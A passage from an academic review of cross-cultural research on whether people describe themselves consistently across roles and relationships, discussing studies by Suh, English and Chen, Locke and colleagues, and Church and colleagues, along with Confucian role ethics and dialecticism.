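For r = .55, the ratio of $s^2$ to $v^2$ is 1.22, and for r = .41 it is 0.69. Koreans who shifted from role to role as much as Americans would still score .41 if the standard deviation of their lasting ratings were about three quarters of the Americans'. Being a little more modest about their virtues and franker about their faults could have that effect. This possibility isn't far-fetched, since the Japanese women studied by Kanagawa and colleagues described themselves more negatively than the Americans did, though Koreans may differ from Japanese in this respect. The standard deviation index that Church and colleagues used avoids this particular problem.

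### Well-being and approval

Suh's second result, which bears directly on the clinical tradition, is that consistency predicted subjective well-being significantly better among the Americans than among the Koreans. In *Subjective Well-Being Across Cultures*, Suh and Oishi (2002) define subjective well-being as being satisfied with one's life, often feeling positive emotions and seldom feeling negative ones. They still think the classic theorists were right that consistent people tend to be happier, but that those theorists overestimated how much consistency matters in itself.

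On this view, how much consistency matters depends on what people rely on in daily life. Someone who looks to her inner self for guidance needs that self to be orderly. Someone whose main concern is getting along with others takes her guidance from them, so her view of herself can be looser. Suh and Choi (2018) report in *Predictors of Subjective Well-Being Across Cultures* that in Korea, people's beliefs about how the important people in their lives judged them predicted well-being better than consistency did.

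Suh and Oishi report that self-esteem, too, is much more strongly associated with well-being in individualist countries than in collectivist ones, where people more often put the goals of their family or group first. Diener and Diener found no significant relation among female students in India. Suh and Oishi treat the self-esteem finding as a parallel to the one on consistency, but the first could also explain the second. If consistency scores partly measure how favourably people describe themselves, and a favourable self-view matters less to happiness in Korea, then the scores will predict happiness less well there even if consistency itself has no effect in either country. Settling this would require separate counts, like Locke's, of consistent good traits and consistent bad traits in both countries.

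The third result is the most important for the view that consistency is a norm. Other people evaluated consistent students more favourably in the United States, but not in Korea. This suggests that Americans reward consistency, and that some of the happiness of consistent Americans may come from that reward. A student who seems two-faced to her friends may be unhappy because they like her less, not because her self lacks unity. If so, she might do well among people who don't mind inconsistency.

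However, the evidence that consistency is rewarded is indirect. Most of Bo's friends have no idea how he behaves with his parents, and his mother knows little about his evenings out. A friend who has seen Bo in only one role can hardly be rating him on how well his roles match. But the friend can see whether he is assertive and sure of himself, and Suh had found that consistent people are more assertive. Perhaps Americans like assertive friends and Koreans care less about assertiveness. That would still be a cultural difference in what people approve of, but it would concern assertiveness rather than consistency.

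A better test is to describe a consistent person and an inconsistent one and ask people which is more likeable. Tolentino, Bautista and colleagues (2003) did this with Filipino respondents in *The effect of identity consistency on likeability* and found no significant preference. That agrees with Suh's result for Korea, but a lack of preference in one sample can't establish that Filipinos care less about consistency than Americans do.

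Suh's dissertation also reports a similar but weaker pattern between men and women within the United States. *Culture and the Self* had suggested that the independent view might describe American women less well. If American women and men differ in the same way as Koreans and Americans, nationality is too crude a label for whatever produces the difference.

### Where the view could fail

Markus and Kitayama count Latin American and African cultures as interdependent too, so if interdependence explains why Koreans and Japanese describe themselves variably, Mexicans and Ghanaians should describe themselves about as variably. If they are instead as consistent as Americans, dialecticism, which Peng and Nisbett trace to Chinese thought, is the better explanation. Cousins, Kanagawa and colleagues, Choi and Choi, and Suh each compared the United States with a single East Asian country, so none of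 them could distinguish between the two explanations.

Countries also differ in many ways besides how people see themselves. Korean and Japanese speakers use different verb forms with a professor than with a close friend, so just thinking about talking to a professor may remind them to behave differently. What parents and friends want from a student may also differ more in Korea than in the United States. An American who faced the same differing demands might vary just as much without having learned a new view of the self. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the demands as well as how people see themselves, which is why later studies asked people what others approve of in each situation.

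If people learn the norm, they should also be able to shift away from it. Suh and Choi describe an experiment by Suh, Diener and Updegraff that gives this idea some support. Americans prompted to think about their relationships judged their satisfaction with life largely by how others evaluated their lives, as Koreans typically do. Koreans prompted to think about what made them unique gave more weight to their own emotions. The experiment concerned satisfaction with life, not consistency, and the effects of such brief prompts have often failed to replicate in social psychology. Still, if a few minutes of reflection can reduce a difference between Koreans and Americans, that difference is unlikely to be fixed.

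All these participants were students, who depend on their parents and answer to professors, and may therefore be at the age when the two roles conflict most. Apart from the reports by Suh's informants, all the data came from what students wrote about themselves. A low score on Suh's index also can't distinguish a student who is changeable in every respect from one who, like Bo, gives nearly the same answers about her parents every time anyone asks.

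## The view that the self can vary between relationships and stay stable within each

In 2007, the American psychologists Tammy English and Serena Chen offered a way to reconcile the two earlier views. People everywhere may need a self they can rely on, but cultures may differ in whether it has to be the same self in every relationship. A woman could meet this need by being consistently one way with her parents and consistently another way with her friends. That would also fit Swann's argument about predictability, which requires only that each partner know what to expect. English and Chen took the idea from Mischel and Shoda's if–then profiles.

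### How one personality can produce different behaviour

Mischel and Shoda compare the study of average traits to the study of climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who recorded only such averages would learn little about why the weather changes. Similarly, averaging Bo's behaviour with his friends and his parents would suggest that he is moderately talkative, although he isn't like that with either group.

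In Mischel and Shoda's theory, people stay the same in how features of a situation set off interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and plans, and in how these set off one another. Bo hears his father's voice rise and takes it as a warning. He expects answering to make things worse, feels anxious, wants calm, and clears the table because that has worked before. Among friends he takes a silence as awkward, expects a joke to end it, and tells one. These links can stay the same even though he behaves differently with his father and his friends. Mischel and Shoda trace the links partly to temperament and partly to experience. People from two cultures might therefore have different links, or have the same links but meet different situations.

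The children at the summer camp also distinguished between different kinds of unpleasant situations. Mischel and Shoda calculated profiles for just the three unpleasant situations: teasing by another child, a warning from an adult, and exclusion from the group's activity as a punishment. The average stability was .48 for verbal aggression, .45 for compliance and .32 for physical aggression, but it was too low to be statistically significant for whining and friendly talk. A child who was aggressive when teased but not when warned, for example, tended to keep that pattern all summer.

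Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda objected that even stable behaviour in the dining hall is little help in predicting how a child will behave elsewhere. They wanted to define situations by features that matter to the people in them, such as criticism from a partner, which can occur anywhere.

### Selves tied to particular people

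For many adults, one such feature is who else is there. Psychologists call a person's knowledge of what they are like with someone important to them a relational self. Chen (2024), in *The Working Self-Concept and Authenticity*, explains that most of what people know about themselves stays in long-term memory, and the current situation brings only part of it to mind. A woman can come to see herself as a daughter for a while when her mother phones, or even when she is shopping for her mother's birthday present.

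Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which a stranger resembles someone important to the participant. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* reports that participants then see themselves more as they are with that important person, even after researchers adjust for how they described themselves beforehand. Facial resemblance alone can produce this effect. This supports the idea of relational selves, because the stranger hasn't asked for anything, so participants can't simply be complying with a request. But they might be responding to wishes they assume the stranger has, for example if they expect a man who looks like their father to dislike interruptions as their father does.

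Relational selves and if–then profiles are thought to exist in all cultures, not just among East Asians. English and Chen asked whether some groups rely on them more than others.

### English and Chen's comparisons

English and Chen's *Culture and Self-Concept Stability* (2007) compared European American undergraduates with Chinese, Japanese and Korean American undergraduates. In the first study, students rated how much they expressed five good traits, including considerate and patient, and five bad ones, including bossy and lazy. Some rated themselves in two college settings, such as a discussion class and a party. Others rated themselves in two settings outside college, such as a restaurant and a grocery store, or in two relationships, one with friends or roommates and one with parents or siblings. English and Chen then correlated each student's two sets of ratings.

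A follow-up study measured stability, by having students describe themselves in the same relationship about 25 weeks apart. The table gives the average correlations.

| Comparison | Asian Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Two relationships | .38 | .56 |
| Two settings | .62 | .53 |
| The same relationship, about 25 weeks apart | .69 | .66 |

The Asian Americans were less consistent than the European Americans across relationships, but not across settings such as a party and a class. If they had a general habit of accepting contradictions in themselves, or of adapting to their surroundings, they should also have varied more across settings. The settings were also no easier to be consistent in, since the European Americans were about as consistent across settings as across relationships. English and Chen concluded that Asian Americans fit their views of themselves to particular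 relationships, while European Americans hold more general ones. They attributed this to the different importance that the two cultures give to relationships.

The stability figures also make it unlikely that the Asian Americans' .38 was just careless answering. Random error lowers every correlation, and psychologists have a standard correction for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{across}}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

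Here $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the reliabilities of the two descriptions. If we use stability over 25 weeks as the estimate of both, the correlation across relationships rises to .38/.69 = .55 for the Asian Americans and .56/.66 = .85 for the European Americans. Both numbers are probably too high, because people change a little in half a year and the correction treats that change as error. The correction also widens the gap between the groups, from .18 to .30.

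English and Chen found a similar but weaker pattern for self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light, and for how important students considered their self-views. The self-enhancement result makes the trait result harder to interpret, because Locke's objection about favourable self-descriptions applies to a form with five good traits and five bad ones. If a student is more modest with her parents, or lazier and moodier at home, the correlation will fall even if nothing else about her changes.

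The stability result has weaknesses too. English and Chen analysed only students who chose the same context both times. Students who had broken with a friend, or no longer thought the friendship important, would probably have chosen another context and been left out of the analysis, and their views of themselves with that friend may have been the least stable. The samples were also small. With fifty students in each group, for example, and the spread of scores usual in such research, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages would be about .10 either way. That is small enough to rule out a difference in stability as large as the .18 difference between the groups across relationships, but not a difference of .05.

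Another problem is that .69, like Ann's .8, may describe the group more than any one student. Perhaps Asian American students in general are more reserved with their parents than with their friends, and remain so for 25 weeks. That would produce both the low correlation across relationships and the high one within them, even if every student had the same relational self.

*Cultural Self-Concept Differences*, a set of course notes on Steven Heine's cultural psychology textbook, describes the result as the "if-then" profile of the East Asian self and says that the self in each relationship stays highly stable over the lifespan. But English and Chen's study covered only 25 weeks, and its participants of East Asian descent were Americans. The groups it compared differ in ancestry, but they may also differ in income, whether their parents are immigrants, and the language they speak at home. In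 their eight-country study, Church and colleagues later measured stability within roles too, which is a more direct test of whether the result holds in other countries.

### Which kind of inconsistency feels false

If the self can be stable within each relationship, variation between relationships should do little harm to people who see themselves that way, while instability within a relationship should trouble anyone. English and Chen tested this in *Self-Concept Consistency and Culture* (2011). European Americans who varied more across relationships felt less authentic and had worse relationships, but East Asian Americans showed no such link. Instability within a relationship was associated with lower authenticity and poorer relationships in both groups.

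This pattern is the best evidence for English and Chen's view, because neither of the earlier views predicts all of it. If people needed the same traits everywhere, inconsistency between relationships should have troubled both groups. If East Asian Americans minded inconsistency less in general, inconsistency within a relationship shouldn't have troubled them either.

Joo, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Perspectives on Self-Change in Close Relationships*, summarise the first finding more cautiously, as a weaker link among East Asians. This wording is safer because a link can exist without reaching statistical significance. The second finding does not show what causes what. For example, if a daughter quarrels with her mother between two questionnaires, the quarrel could make her describe herself differently, feel false around her mother and rate the relationship lower.

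Change within a relationship is not always a bad sign. In the first of three studies, Joo and colleagues asked 191 people to judge imaginary couples, some of whom had changed for the sake of the relationship. Hong Kong Chinese participants rated the relationships of couples who had changed more favorably, relative to those of couples who hadn't, than European Americans did. Researchers can't distinguish this kind of change from fluctuation with only two measurements. A son who has become steadily more patient with his father gets the same low stability score as one whose patience varies from day to day.

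Chen now thinks that feeling authentic means being true to whichever self is active at the moment. A woman may feel like herself when she gives orders to a younger sibling but false when she is equally forceful with her boss, because different selves are active. Gan and Chen (2017) had people think about how the self they are with someone close to them resembles or differs from their general self or their ideal self. People felt much less authentic after thinking about how they fell short of their ideal, but thinking about differences from their general self had little effect. So Bo might feel authentic as a quiet son if he wants to be that kind of son.

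But Chen also reports that people feel more authentic when they recall having power over someone than when they recall someone having power over them. Chen explains that powerful people can say what they think, while people with little power often can't. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, which implies that an employee who keeps her opinions to herself should feel authentic, because she is acting as her low-power self usually does. If she feels false, she must be comparing her behaviour with opinions she holds independently of that relationship. Students have less power with their parents than with their friends, so some who are quiet at home may be hiding something rather than being a different, equally genuine self.

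People of the same ethnicity also differ from one another. In four experiments with Asian Americans, Mok (2022), in *Feeling at Home in Two Cultural Worlds*, found that whether conforming to the norms of one of their own cultural groups felt true or false depended on how well their Asian and American identities fitted together. Zhang, Noels and colleagues (2017), in *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons*, similarly found that Chinese Canadians with better integrated identities described themselves more similarly with a Chinese Canadian friend and a European Canadian friend. Comparisons that use ethnicity to stand for culture average over these differences.

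### Parents and friends in Canada

In comparing relationships, English and Chen always set friends or roommates against family, so they couldn't show whether Asian Americans vary between relationships in general or only when family is involved. Locke, Sadler and McDonald (2019), in *Cross-Situational Consistency of Trait Expressions and Injunctive Norms*, separated these possibilities by asking Canadian students about their relationships with parents, siblings, friends and professors. Parents and siblings are both family, siblings and friends are both about the students' age, and professors are neither family nor that age.

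The participants, 166 Asian Canadian and 220 European Canadian undergraduates at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, rated how often they expressed each of twenty traits with parents, siblings or similar relatives, friends, and professors. The list contained English and Chen's ten traits and ten more neutral ones, such as quiet, outspoken, formal and carefree. Students then rated how often the other people in each situation would think it desirable or appropriate for them to express each trait. These ratings measured perceived injunctive norms.

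Locke and colleagues also subtracted people's ratings of what others wanted from their ratings of themselves. Bo, for example, rates himself 6 on "talkative" with friends and 3 with parents. If he thinks his friends want a 5 and his parents a 2, his behaviour varies but stays one point above what he thinks they want.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the average correlation for Asian Canadians and the second is that for European Canadians.

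| Situations compared | Own behaviour | What others want | Behaviour minus what others want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and friends | .49 / .62 | .56 / .66 | .18 / .19 |
| Parents and siblings | .56 / .72 | .65 / .71 | .36 / .42 |
| Parents and professors | .35 / .34 | .67 / .70 | .09 / .15 |
| Friends and siblings | .60 / .62 | .76 / .77 | .26 / .29 |
| Friends and professors | .42 / .49 | .52 / .55 | .23 / .23 |
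| Siblings and professors | .10 / .20 | .53 / .53 | .05 / .09 |

Asian Canadians were significantly less consistent than European Canadians only when the comparison was between parents and friends or between parents and siblings. The two groups were equally consistent between friends and siblings, so family as such doesn't explain the gap. They also didn't differ in consistency between parents and professors. Locke and colleagues suggest this is because Asian Canadian students are formal with both.

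The students' beliefs about what others wanted showed a similar pattern, though the difference for parents and siblings was only marginal. Asian Canadians saw a bigger gap than European Canadians between what their parents and their friends wanted. They didn't follow other people's wishes more closely, though people with more interdependent selves might be expected to. Once Locke and colleagues subtracted those wishes, the groups no longer differed significantly in consistency.

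In Mischel and Shoda's terms, the two groups may share the same if–then rule ("if people want me to be quiet, then I am quiet") but face different conditions. English and Chen's results could have the same explanation. Immigrant parents who want a quiet daughter in September probably still want one in March, so steady wishes would produce the .69 as easily as a steady relational self would. The groups might not differ at all in discussion classes and at parties, where students mostly meet other students.

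Another result supports this reading. Asian Canadians who said their parents felt strongly Canadian were about as consistent as European Canadians. They were more outspoken, casual and carefree with these parents, and thought the parents approved. How Canadian or Asian the students themselves felt made no difference. The parents' identity had a modest effect, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in consistency between parents and friends and 6 per cent between parents and siblings. The students' own identification is an imperfect test, because someone can feel wholly Canadian and still have picked up habits of thought at home.

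The subtraction is inconclusive because a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both, which pushes correlations towards zero and makes any gap between groups harder to detect. Even so, the European Canadians scored slightly higher in five of the six comparisons and the same in the sixth. Students may also infer what their parents want partly from their own behaviour at home, in which case subtracting those wishes removes some of the students' own dispositions.

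Locke and colleagues acknowledge that the norms don't explain everything. Between parents and siblings, the groups differed by .16 in behaviour but only by .06 in what they thought others wanted. Some of the Asian Canadians may have talked less at home because they had to switch from English to another language, or because strict parenting in childhood had left them quieter than their parents now wished. Interdependence or dialecticism could also explain some of the remainder.

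The study also supports only limited conclusions about English and Chen's students. Most of the Asian Canadians' parents came from China, India, the Philippines or Vietnam, and few from Japan or Korea. The study's participants described themselves only once, so it can't show whether either group was stable within relationships.

### A person made up of roles

Locke and colleagues' subtraction assumes that what other people want from a student can be separated from what the student brings. Two American philosophers, Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, would question that. In *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016), they argue that for Confucius, a person consists of his roles, such as son, friend and teacher, and the relationships in which he lives them, rather than existing first as an individual and then taking them on. On this view, if one took away everything that Bo is to his parents, his friends and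 everyone else, no truer Bo would remain. People also differ from actors, who can leave their roles when the performance ends.

Ames and Rosemont make a stronger claim than English and Chen, who hold that people store different knowledge about themselves for different relationships. All of that knowledge could still belong to one individual, so a psychologist can believe in relational selves without believing that there is nothing else to a person. Ames and Rosemont are describing what a person is and how people ought to live, so correlations between questionnaires can't confirm their claim.

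The *Analects*, a collection of sayings and stories about Confucius, has passages that fit this view. In his home village Confucius seems hardly able to speak, while at court and in the ancestral temple he speaks fluently, though with care. In another passage, two students ask whether they should act at once on what they have learned. Confucius tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first and tells Ran You to go ahead. When a third student asks why the answers differ, Confucius explains that Ran You holds back and needs urging, while Zilu has energy enough for two and needs restraint. Confucius would look inconsistent on a trait questionnaire, though he has the same aim with both students, which is to correct their tendencies.

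Other passages fit less well, because they praise people whom circumstances can't change. Confucius says that we notice only in the cold of winter that the pine and the cypress keep their leaves. He also says that an army can lose its commander, but no one can take away even a common man's will. Mencius, the most influential of his early followers, admired the man whom wealth can't corrupt and force can't bend. Edward Slingerland argued in *The Situationist Critique and Early Confucian Virtue Ethics* (2011) that the early Confucians wanted virtues that would hold across situations, and knew that acquiring them took long training.

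Confucius calls the "village worthy" a thief of virtue. Mencius explains that this man agrees with the customs of his time and pleases everyone, so that nobody can find anything to criticise. He might score very well on English and Chen's measures, because he could be stable with each partner, give each one what they expect, and feel authentic throughout. If he is still a fraud, there must be some standard besides whether his partners are satisfied.

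Ames and Rosemont can reply that roles have standards that the partner doesn't set. In the *Classic of Family Reverence*, which they also translated, Confucius denies that a son's duty is simply to obey, and says that a son must protest when his father is about to do wrong. Steadfastness would then mean living each role well. But someone has to judge what counts as wrong, and the role of son probably can't supply that judgment by itself. If Bo's father were about to cheat a customer and Bo stayed silent, as he usually does at home, he would be a worse son, even though his description of himself with his parents would remain stable.

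## In which countries self-descriptions vary more

Comparing one Asian group with one Western group can't separate the effects of interdependence from those of dialecticism. If interdependence makes people's self-descriptions vary more across situations, Mexicans and Filipinos should resemble the Japanese. If dialecticism is the cause, the Chinese should resemble the Japanese, but Mexicans should not. Timothy Church and his collaborators gathered data in enough countries to test both predictions.

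### Japan on its own

*Culture, Cross-Role Consistency, and Adjustment* (Church, Anderson-Harumi and colleagues, 2008) compared students in six countries. The eight-country study of 2012 added China and Venezuela. The table gives the average within-person correlation between roles. The last column gives the standard deviation index, on which a high score means low consistency.

| Country | Correlation, 2008 | Correlation, 2012 | Correlation a month later | Standard deviation index, 2012 |
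|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | .52 | .43 | .43 | .81 |
| Philippines | .68 | .61 | .59 | .70 |
| Australia | .60 | .63 | .68 | .69 |
| Mexico | .65 | .65 | .64 | .71 |
| United States | .65 | .68 | .70 | .69 |
| Malaysia | .67 | .69 | .64 | .63 |
| China | – | .69 | .71 | .65 |
| Venezuela | – | .71 | – | .70 |

Japan differs from the other countries, whose order neither theory would predict. In 2008 the Filipino and Malaysian averages were above the Australian one. In 2012 the Chinese and Malaysian students were level with the Americans. Church and colleagues had predicted a correlation of at least .40 in every country, and Japan only just reached it, with a margin of error from .38 to .47.

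The size of the gap between Japan and the United States depends on the index. It is wide when measured by correlation. On the standard deviation index it is .12 of a point on a five-point scale, and students within each country differ a good deal from one another. A randomly chosen Japanese student would be more variable than a randomly chosen American student only about two times in three. When the students repeated the ratings a month later, Japan still had the highest average variability, but it was not significantly higher than that of Mexico or the Philippines.

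The algebra that applied to Suh's Koreans suggests why the correlation shows a bigger gap. If the American students had shifted between roles as much as the Japanese students did, but had kept their own spread of ratings from trait to trait, their correlation would have fallen from .68 to roughly .61. The rest of the drop to .43 would then come from the Japanese students rating their good and bad traits closer together. This rough estimate suggests that modesty, or a preference for the middle of the scale, contributes at least as much to the gap as changeability does.

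Locke and colleagues cite a British study that points to the same conclusion. Gage, Coker and Jobson (2015) found that East Asians who had lived in Britain for less than five years were less likely than British natives to say they had the same good traits in every situation, but more likely to say they had the same bad ones. If the East Asians were simply more changeable, they should have been less likely to say either.

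Careless answering is a less likely explanation. When students described themselves in the same roles a month later, the Japanese students' ratings had moved by an average of .63 of a point, up or down. Ratings moved about as much in Mexico and the Philippines (.64 each) and Malaysia (.66), yet students there were more consistent across roles. Japan did have the lowest average correlation between the two sets of descriptions, .64, compared with .69 to .82 in the other six countries retested.

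The retest also extends English and Chen's idea beyond the United States. Unlike English and Chen's figures, Church and colleagues' if–then profiles leave out whatever a whole group does in a role. The profiles' stability averaged .55 in both Japan and the United States, and .58 in China. So Japanese students varied the most between roles, but their patterns were as stable as American students'. Stable patterns turned up in all seven countries, not only those in East Asia, and were weakest in Malaysia, at .38.

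### Studies by other researchers

Locke and colleagues (2017) reviewed the earlier comparisons. Of seven studies that compared Western countries with China or Southeast Asia, four found no difference. These included both of Church's studies and one by Katigbak and colleagues (2013), who found similar consistency in China, the United States, Mexico and Venezuela. Dunkel, Minor and Babineau (2010) found less consistency in Singapore than in the West, and Boucher (2011) found less in China. The seventh study, by Locke, Zheng and Smith (2010), found slightly more consistency in China than in the United States. But all three studies that included Japan or Korea found less consistency there.

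China is therefore the main disputed case. Church and colleagues suggest that Boucher's modest result may come from relying on a correlation, which also depends on how much ratings differ from trait to trait. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because their own correlations have the same weakness and show no gap between Chinese and American students. Boucher's Chinese students may also have differed from Church's, who came from three universities in Beijing and one in Kaifeng. University students in the capital are hardly typical of China.

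The evidence on Korea is thin because in this tally it comes only from Suh's work. The result for Japan has held up better. Locke and colleagues collected new data from nearly 1,900 students in nine countries and found that living in Japan was again associated with lower consistency, while living in Latin America (Ecuador, Mexico or Venezuela) was associated with higher consistency. The Latin American result fits poorly with Markus and Kitayama's classification of those cultures as interdependent.

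The answer can also depend on which roles a study compares. In the later Canadian study by Locke and colleagues, students of Asian descent were less consistent only between how they were with their parents and with people their own age.

### Self-construal and strict norms

Defenders of interdependence could reply that "collectivist" is a crude label for a country, and that researchers should measure how people see themselves. Church and colleagues measured this with separate scales for the independent self, the self in close relationships and the self as a member of groups.

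The scores don't match the usual picture. The Japanese students had the lowest average on the independent scale, 3.82 out of 6, but they also had the lowest averages on both interdependent scales. Mexicans and Venezuelans scored highest on independence, well above the Americans. Other researchers had found similar results for Japan and Mexico, so this wasn't just an unlucky sample. If Mexicans are more individualist than the theory assumes, their high consistency is weaker evidence against it, and the Philippines and Malaysia are then harder for it to explain than Mexico is.

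Interdependence is unlikely to explain why Japanese students' self-descriptions vary more, since Japanese students scored low on it. Low independence accounted for none of the difference between Japan and any of the six countries where the researchers could test it, and the Chinese students scored about as low on independence as the Japanese students.

The questionnaire may be at fault, because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. A Japanese student who thinks she cares less about her group than her classmates do may give a low rating even if she cares a great deal by American standards. Vignoles and colleagues note that the common self-report scales often fail to show the cultural differences that the theory predicts. They also think research has relied too heavily on comparing North Americans with East Asians. If the scales are faulty, this part of the theory remains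 untested, but it is still a problem that Filipinos and Malaysians describe themselves as consistently as Americans do.

Another possibility is that strict rules force people to behave differently in different situations. Psychologists call a culture tight if it has strong norms and punishes people who break them. Japan scored as the tightest of the eight countries and Venezuela as the loosest. But tightness did not account for Japan's lower consistency in any of the five comparisons the researchers could make, and Malaysian and Chinese students rated their countries nearly as tight. The scale measures how people see their society as a whole. Church and colleagues suspect that this is the wrong level at which to look for an effect on individuals, because someone may live among strict norms and ignore them.

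Another result suggests that Japanese students are not unusually sensitive to roles. Students rated how well each role met five needs, including autonomy, close contact with people who care about them, and pleasure. In all eight countries, they described themselves as more extraverted in the roles that met these needs better. Each one-point increase in pleasure on the five-point scale went with an increase in extraversion of .45 in the United States and .37 in Japan. The researchers couldn't tell which came first, since talkative people may get more pleasure from company. But if Japanese students don't react more strongly to a given difference between roles, perhaps they vary more because their roles differ more.

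### Dialecticism

Dialecticism did much better. English and Chen had already found, in Study 2a of their 2007 article, that it accounted for the lower consistency of Asian Americans. Boucher reported the same for Chinese students. Church and colleagues tested it on Japan with mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of a difference between two groups runs through a third variable. If $c$ is the whole difference, $a$ the difference between the groups on the third variable, and $b$ the link between that variable and the outcome within the groups, then

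$$c = c' + ab$$

where $c'$ is the difference that remains. In the comparison with the United States, Japanese students scored higher on dialecticism ($a$ = .67), and more dialectical students varied more from role to role ($b$ = .25). Multiplying the two gives .17. The whole difference in variability was .30, so .13 remained. (All these figures are in standardised units.)

| Japan compared with | Whole difference in variability | Difference remaining after dialecticism |
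|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | .27 | −.12 |
| Mexico | .26 | .10 |
| Australia | .30 | .12 |
| United States | .30 | .13 |
| Philippines | .26 | .14 |
| Malaysia | .41 | .31 |

For the four countries outside Asia, the difference that remained after accounting for dialecticism was no longer statistically significant. Researchers call this "full" mediation, but the term is too strong, because .13 of the original .30 remained and might well have been significant in a larger sample. For Malaysia, dialecticism explained only about a quarter of the difference.

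The Chinese results count strongly against this explanation. On the seven-point dialecticism scale, the Americans averaged 3.49, the Chinese students 4.22 and the Japanese 4.39, and the Chinese and Japanese averages didn't differ significantly. If dialecticism made self-descriptions vary more, the Chinese students' should have varied noticeably more than the Americans', but their average on the standard deviation index was slightly lower. Filipinos and Malaysians, who scored just above 4 on dialecticism, didn't vary more than Americans either.

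The mediation tests couldn't reveal this, because the researchers could run them only where Japan differed from the other country in both consistency and dialecticism. China didn't differ from Japan in dialecticism, so it was excluded. Something else in China might cancel the effect of dialecticism, but nobody has identified it. Or dialectical individuals may vary more in many countries, while some other cause makes Japan different. A variable can pass a mediation test if Japan happens to score high on it and it predicts variability among individuals, even if it doesn't cause the national difference.

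Part of the link is also built into the scale. One item reads "I often change the way I am, depending on who I am with", and Bo would have to agree with it whatever he thinks about contradiction. This problem especially affects English and Chen's analysis, because they concentrated on the items about changing behaviour, which they considered the most relevant.

Church and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their six tests with each part of the scale separately. The items on changing behaviour passed all six, those on changing beliefs passed five, and those on contradiction passed four. When the items on beliefs and contradiction passed, their effects were on average about half as large as those for behaviour. Asking the same question twice therefore seems to have inflated dialecticism's success. The reply is still reasonable, because it shows that the repetition wasn't the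 only cause, but it doesn't explain the results for China.

Dialectical thinkers should also expect to change over time, but the evidence is again mixed. Dialecticism partly explained why Japanese and Malaysian students were less stable from month to month than Americans and Australians, but it did not do so for Filipinos. Despite their dialecticism, the Chinese students were about as stable as the Americans.

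### Canadians with two cultures

Comparisons between countries such as Japan and Mexico can't separate the effect of dialecticism from the effects of everything else that differs between them. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* reduces this problem with four studies comparing Canadian students, who live in the same country but have different family backgrounds. The researchers also thought that people who feel their two cultural identities fit together might describe themselves more consistently, because they have less contradiction to put up with and so might think less dialectically.

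The first study included 81 Chinese Canadians and their friends from the two groups. The Chinese Canadians who thought of themselves more as a blend of two cultures tended to be more consistent (r = .31). Consistency was not significantly related to feeling little conflict between the cultures.

The second study is the most useful for telling which countries' self-descriptions vary more. Students described what they are like with a parent and with a friend, and completed the full dialecticism scale.

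| Group | Number of students | Average consistency | Average dialecticism (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian Canadians | 101 | .47 | 4.01 |
| Latino Canadians | 70 | .64 | 3.63 |
| European Canadians | 65 | .61 | 3.62 |

Latino students, whose cultures psychologists usually class as collectivist but not dialectical, were as consistent as European Canadians. Dialecticism accounted for part of the gap between the East Asian students and each of the other groups, but both gaps remained significant when it was controlled for.

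Within the East Asian group, however, only the items on changing behaviour predicted consistency (r = −.40). The items on contradiction and on changing beliefs did not. Church and colleagues' reply that the other parts of the scale also work therefore does not hold for the group the theory mainly concerns. Among the Latino students, the scale as a whole predicted consistency well (r = −.44), which suggests that whatever it measures can develop without any East Asian tradition. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people may become more dialectical by having to deal with contradictions in their own lives.

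The links with identity were weaker and less regular. Among the East Asian students, those who felt more blended were a little more consistent, while among the Latino students consistency was linked to feeling less conflict instead. In the third study, of 163 students from various non-European backgrounds, consistency was again linked only with conflict (r = −.21). This time the mediator was the items on changing beliefs, but they explained very little of the link, moving the coefficient only from −.21 to −.19.

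In the fourth study, 186 students in Toronto described themselves in general rather than in particular roles. The researchers measured inconsistency by how far students claimed both of two opposed traits, such as quiet and talkative, or agreed with both favourable and unfavourable statements about themselves. One index doubles the smaller of the two ratings, so a student who rates both traits 7 scores 14, and one who rates them 7 and 1 scores 2. Students whose cultural identities were in harmony had slightly less mixed opinions of themselves (correlations of about −.17), but they claimed opposed traits about as often as other students.

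All four studies are correlational, and Zhang and colleagues say the cause could run the other way. A student who readily accepts contradiction may feel no need to reconcile being Korean with being Canadian, or being quiet at home with being loud elsewhere. They also cite experiments that manipulated dialectical thinking, which are better evidence of cause, but those experiments concerned mixed views of oneself in general, not differences between roles.

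The Canadian results are also hard to reconcile with those from China. The gap between .47 and .61 is almost the same as the one Locke and colleagues found between parents and friends in Ontario. If students of East Asian descent are less consistent because of a way of thinking their families brought with them, the gap should be at least as large among people who never left. Yet the Chinese students in Church's study were as consistent as the Americans. That comparison averages over ten pairs of roles, so it could hide a difference between parents and friends. If there is no such difference, something about growing up in an immigrant family probably matters, such as having parents who want one kind of behaviour and Canadian friends who want another. But Latino Canadians grow up in immigrant families too, and just over half of those in the second study were born abroad, compared with about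 a third of the East Asian students. Perhaps the Latino students' parents and friends want similar things from them, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about this.

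## Whether behaviour varies, or only what people say about themselves

A student may behave differently with her parents and her friends because they want different things from her. To test this, researchers have to ask students to describe both themselves and what other people want from them. Locke and colleagues did so in their nine-country study, and found that differences in what others want don't explain the low consistency of Japanese students. Their results suggest that Japanese and American students may differ partly in how favourably they describe themselves. Other researchers have tried to measure behaviour more directly by asking people about a particular moment or conversation instead of about themselves in general.

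### What other people want, and what is left over

The students rated their own behaviour and what others would approve of, on twenty traits in each of four situations (with parents, siblings, friends and professors). Locke later used the same traits and situations in Canada. Each student made 160 ratings on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always").

If Maria is outspoken with both her parents and her friends, she may have an outspoken nature or may simply be obliging them. To separate these possibilities, Locke and colleagues predicted a student's ratings in one situation from her ratings in another, while taking account of what she thought people wanted:

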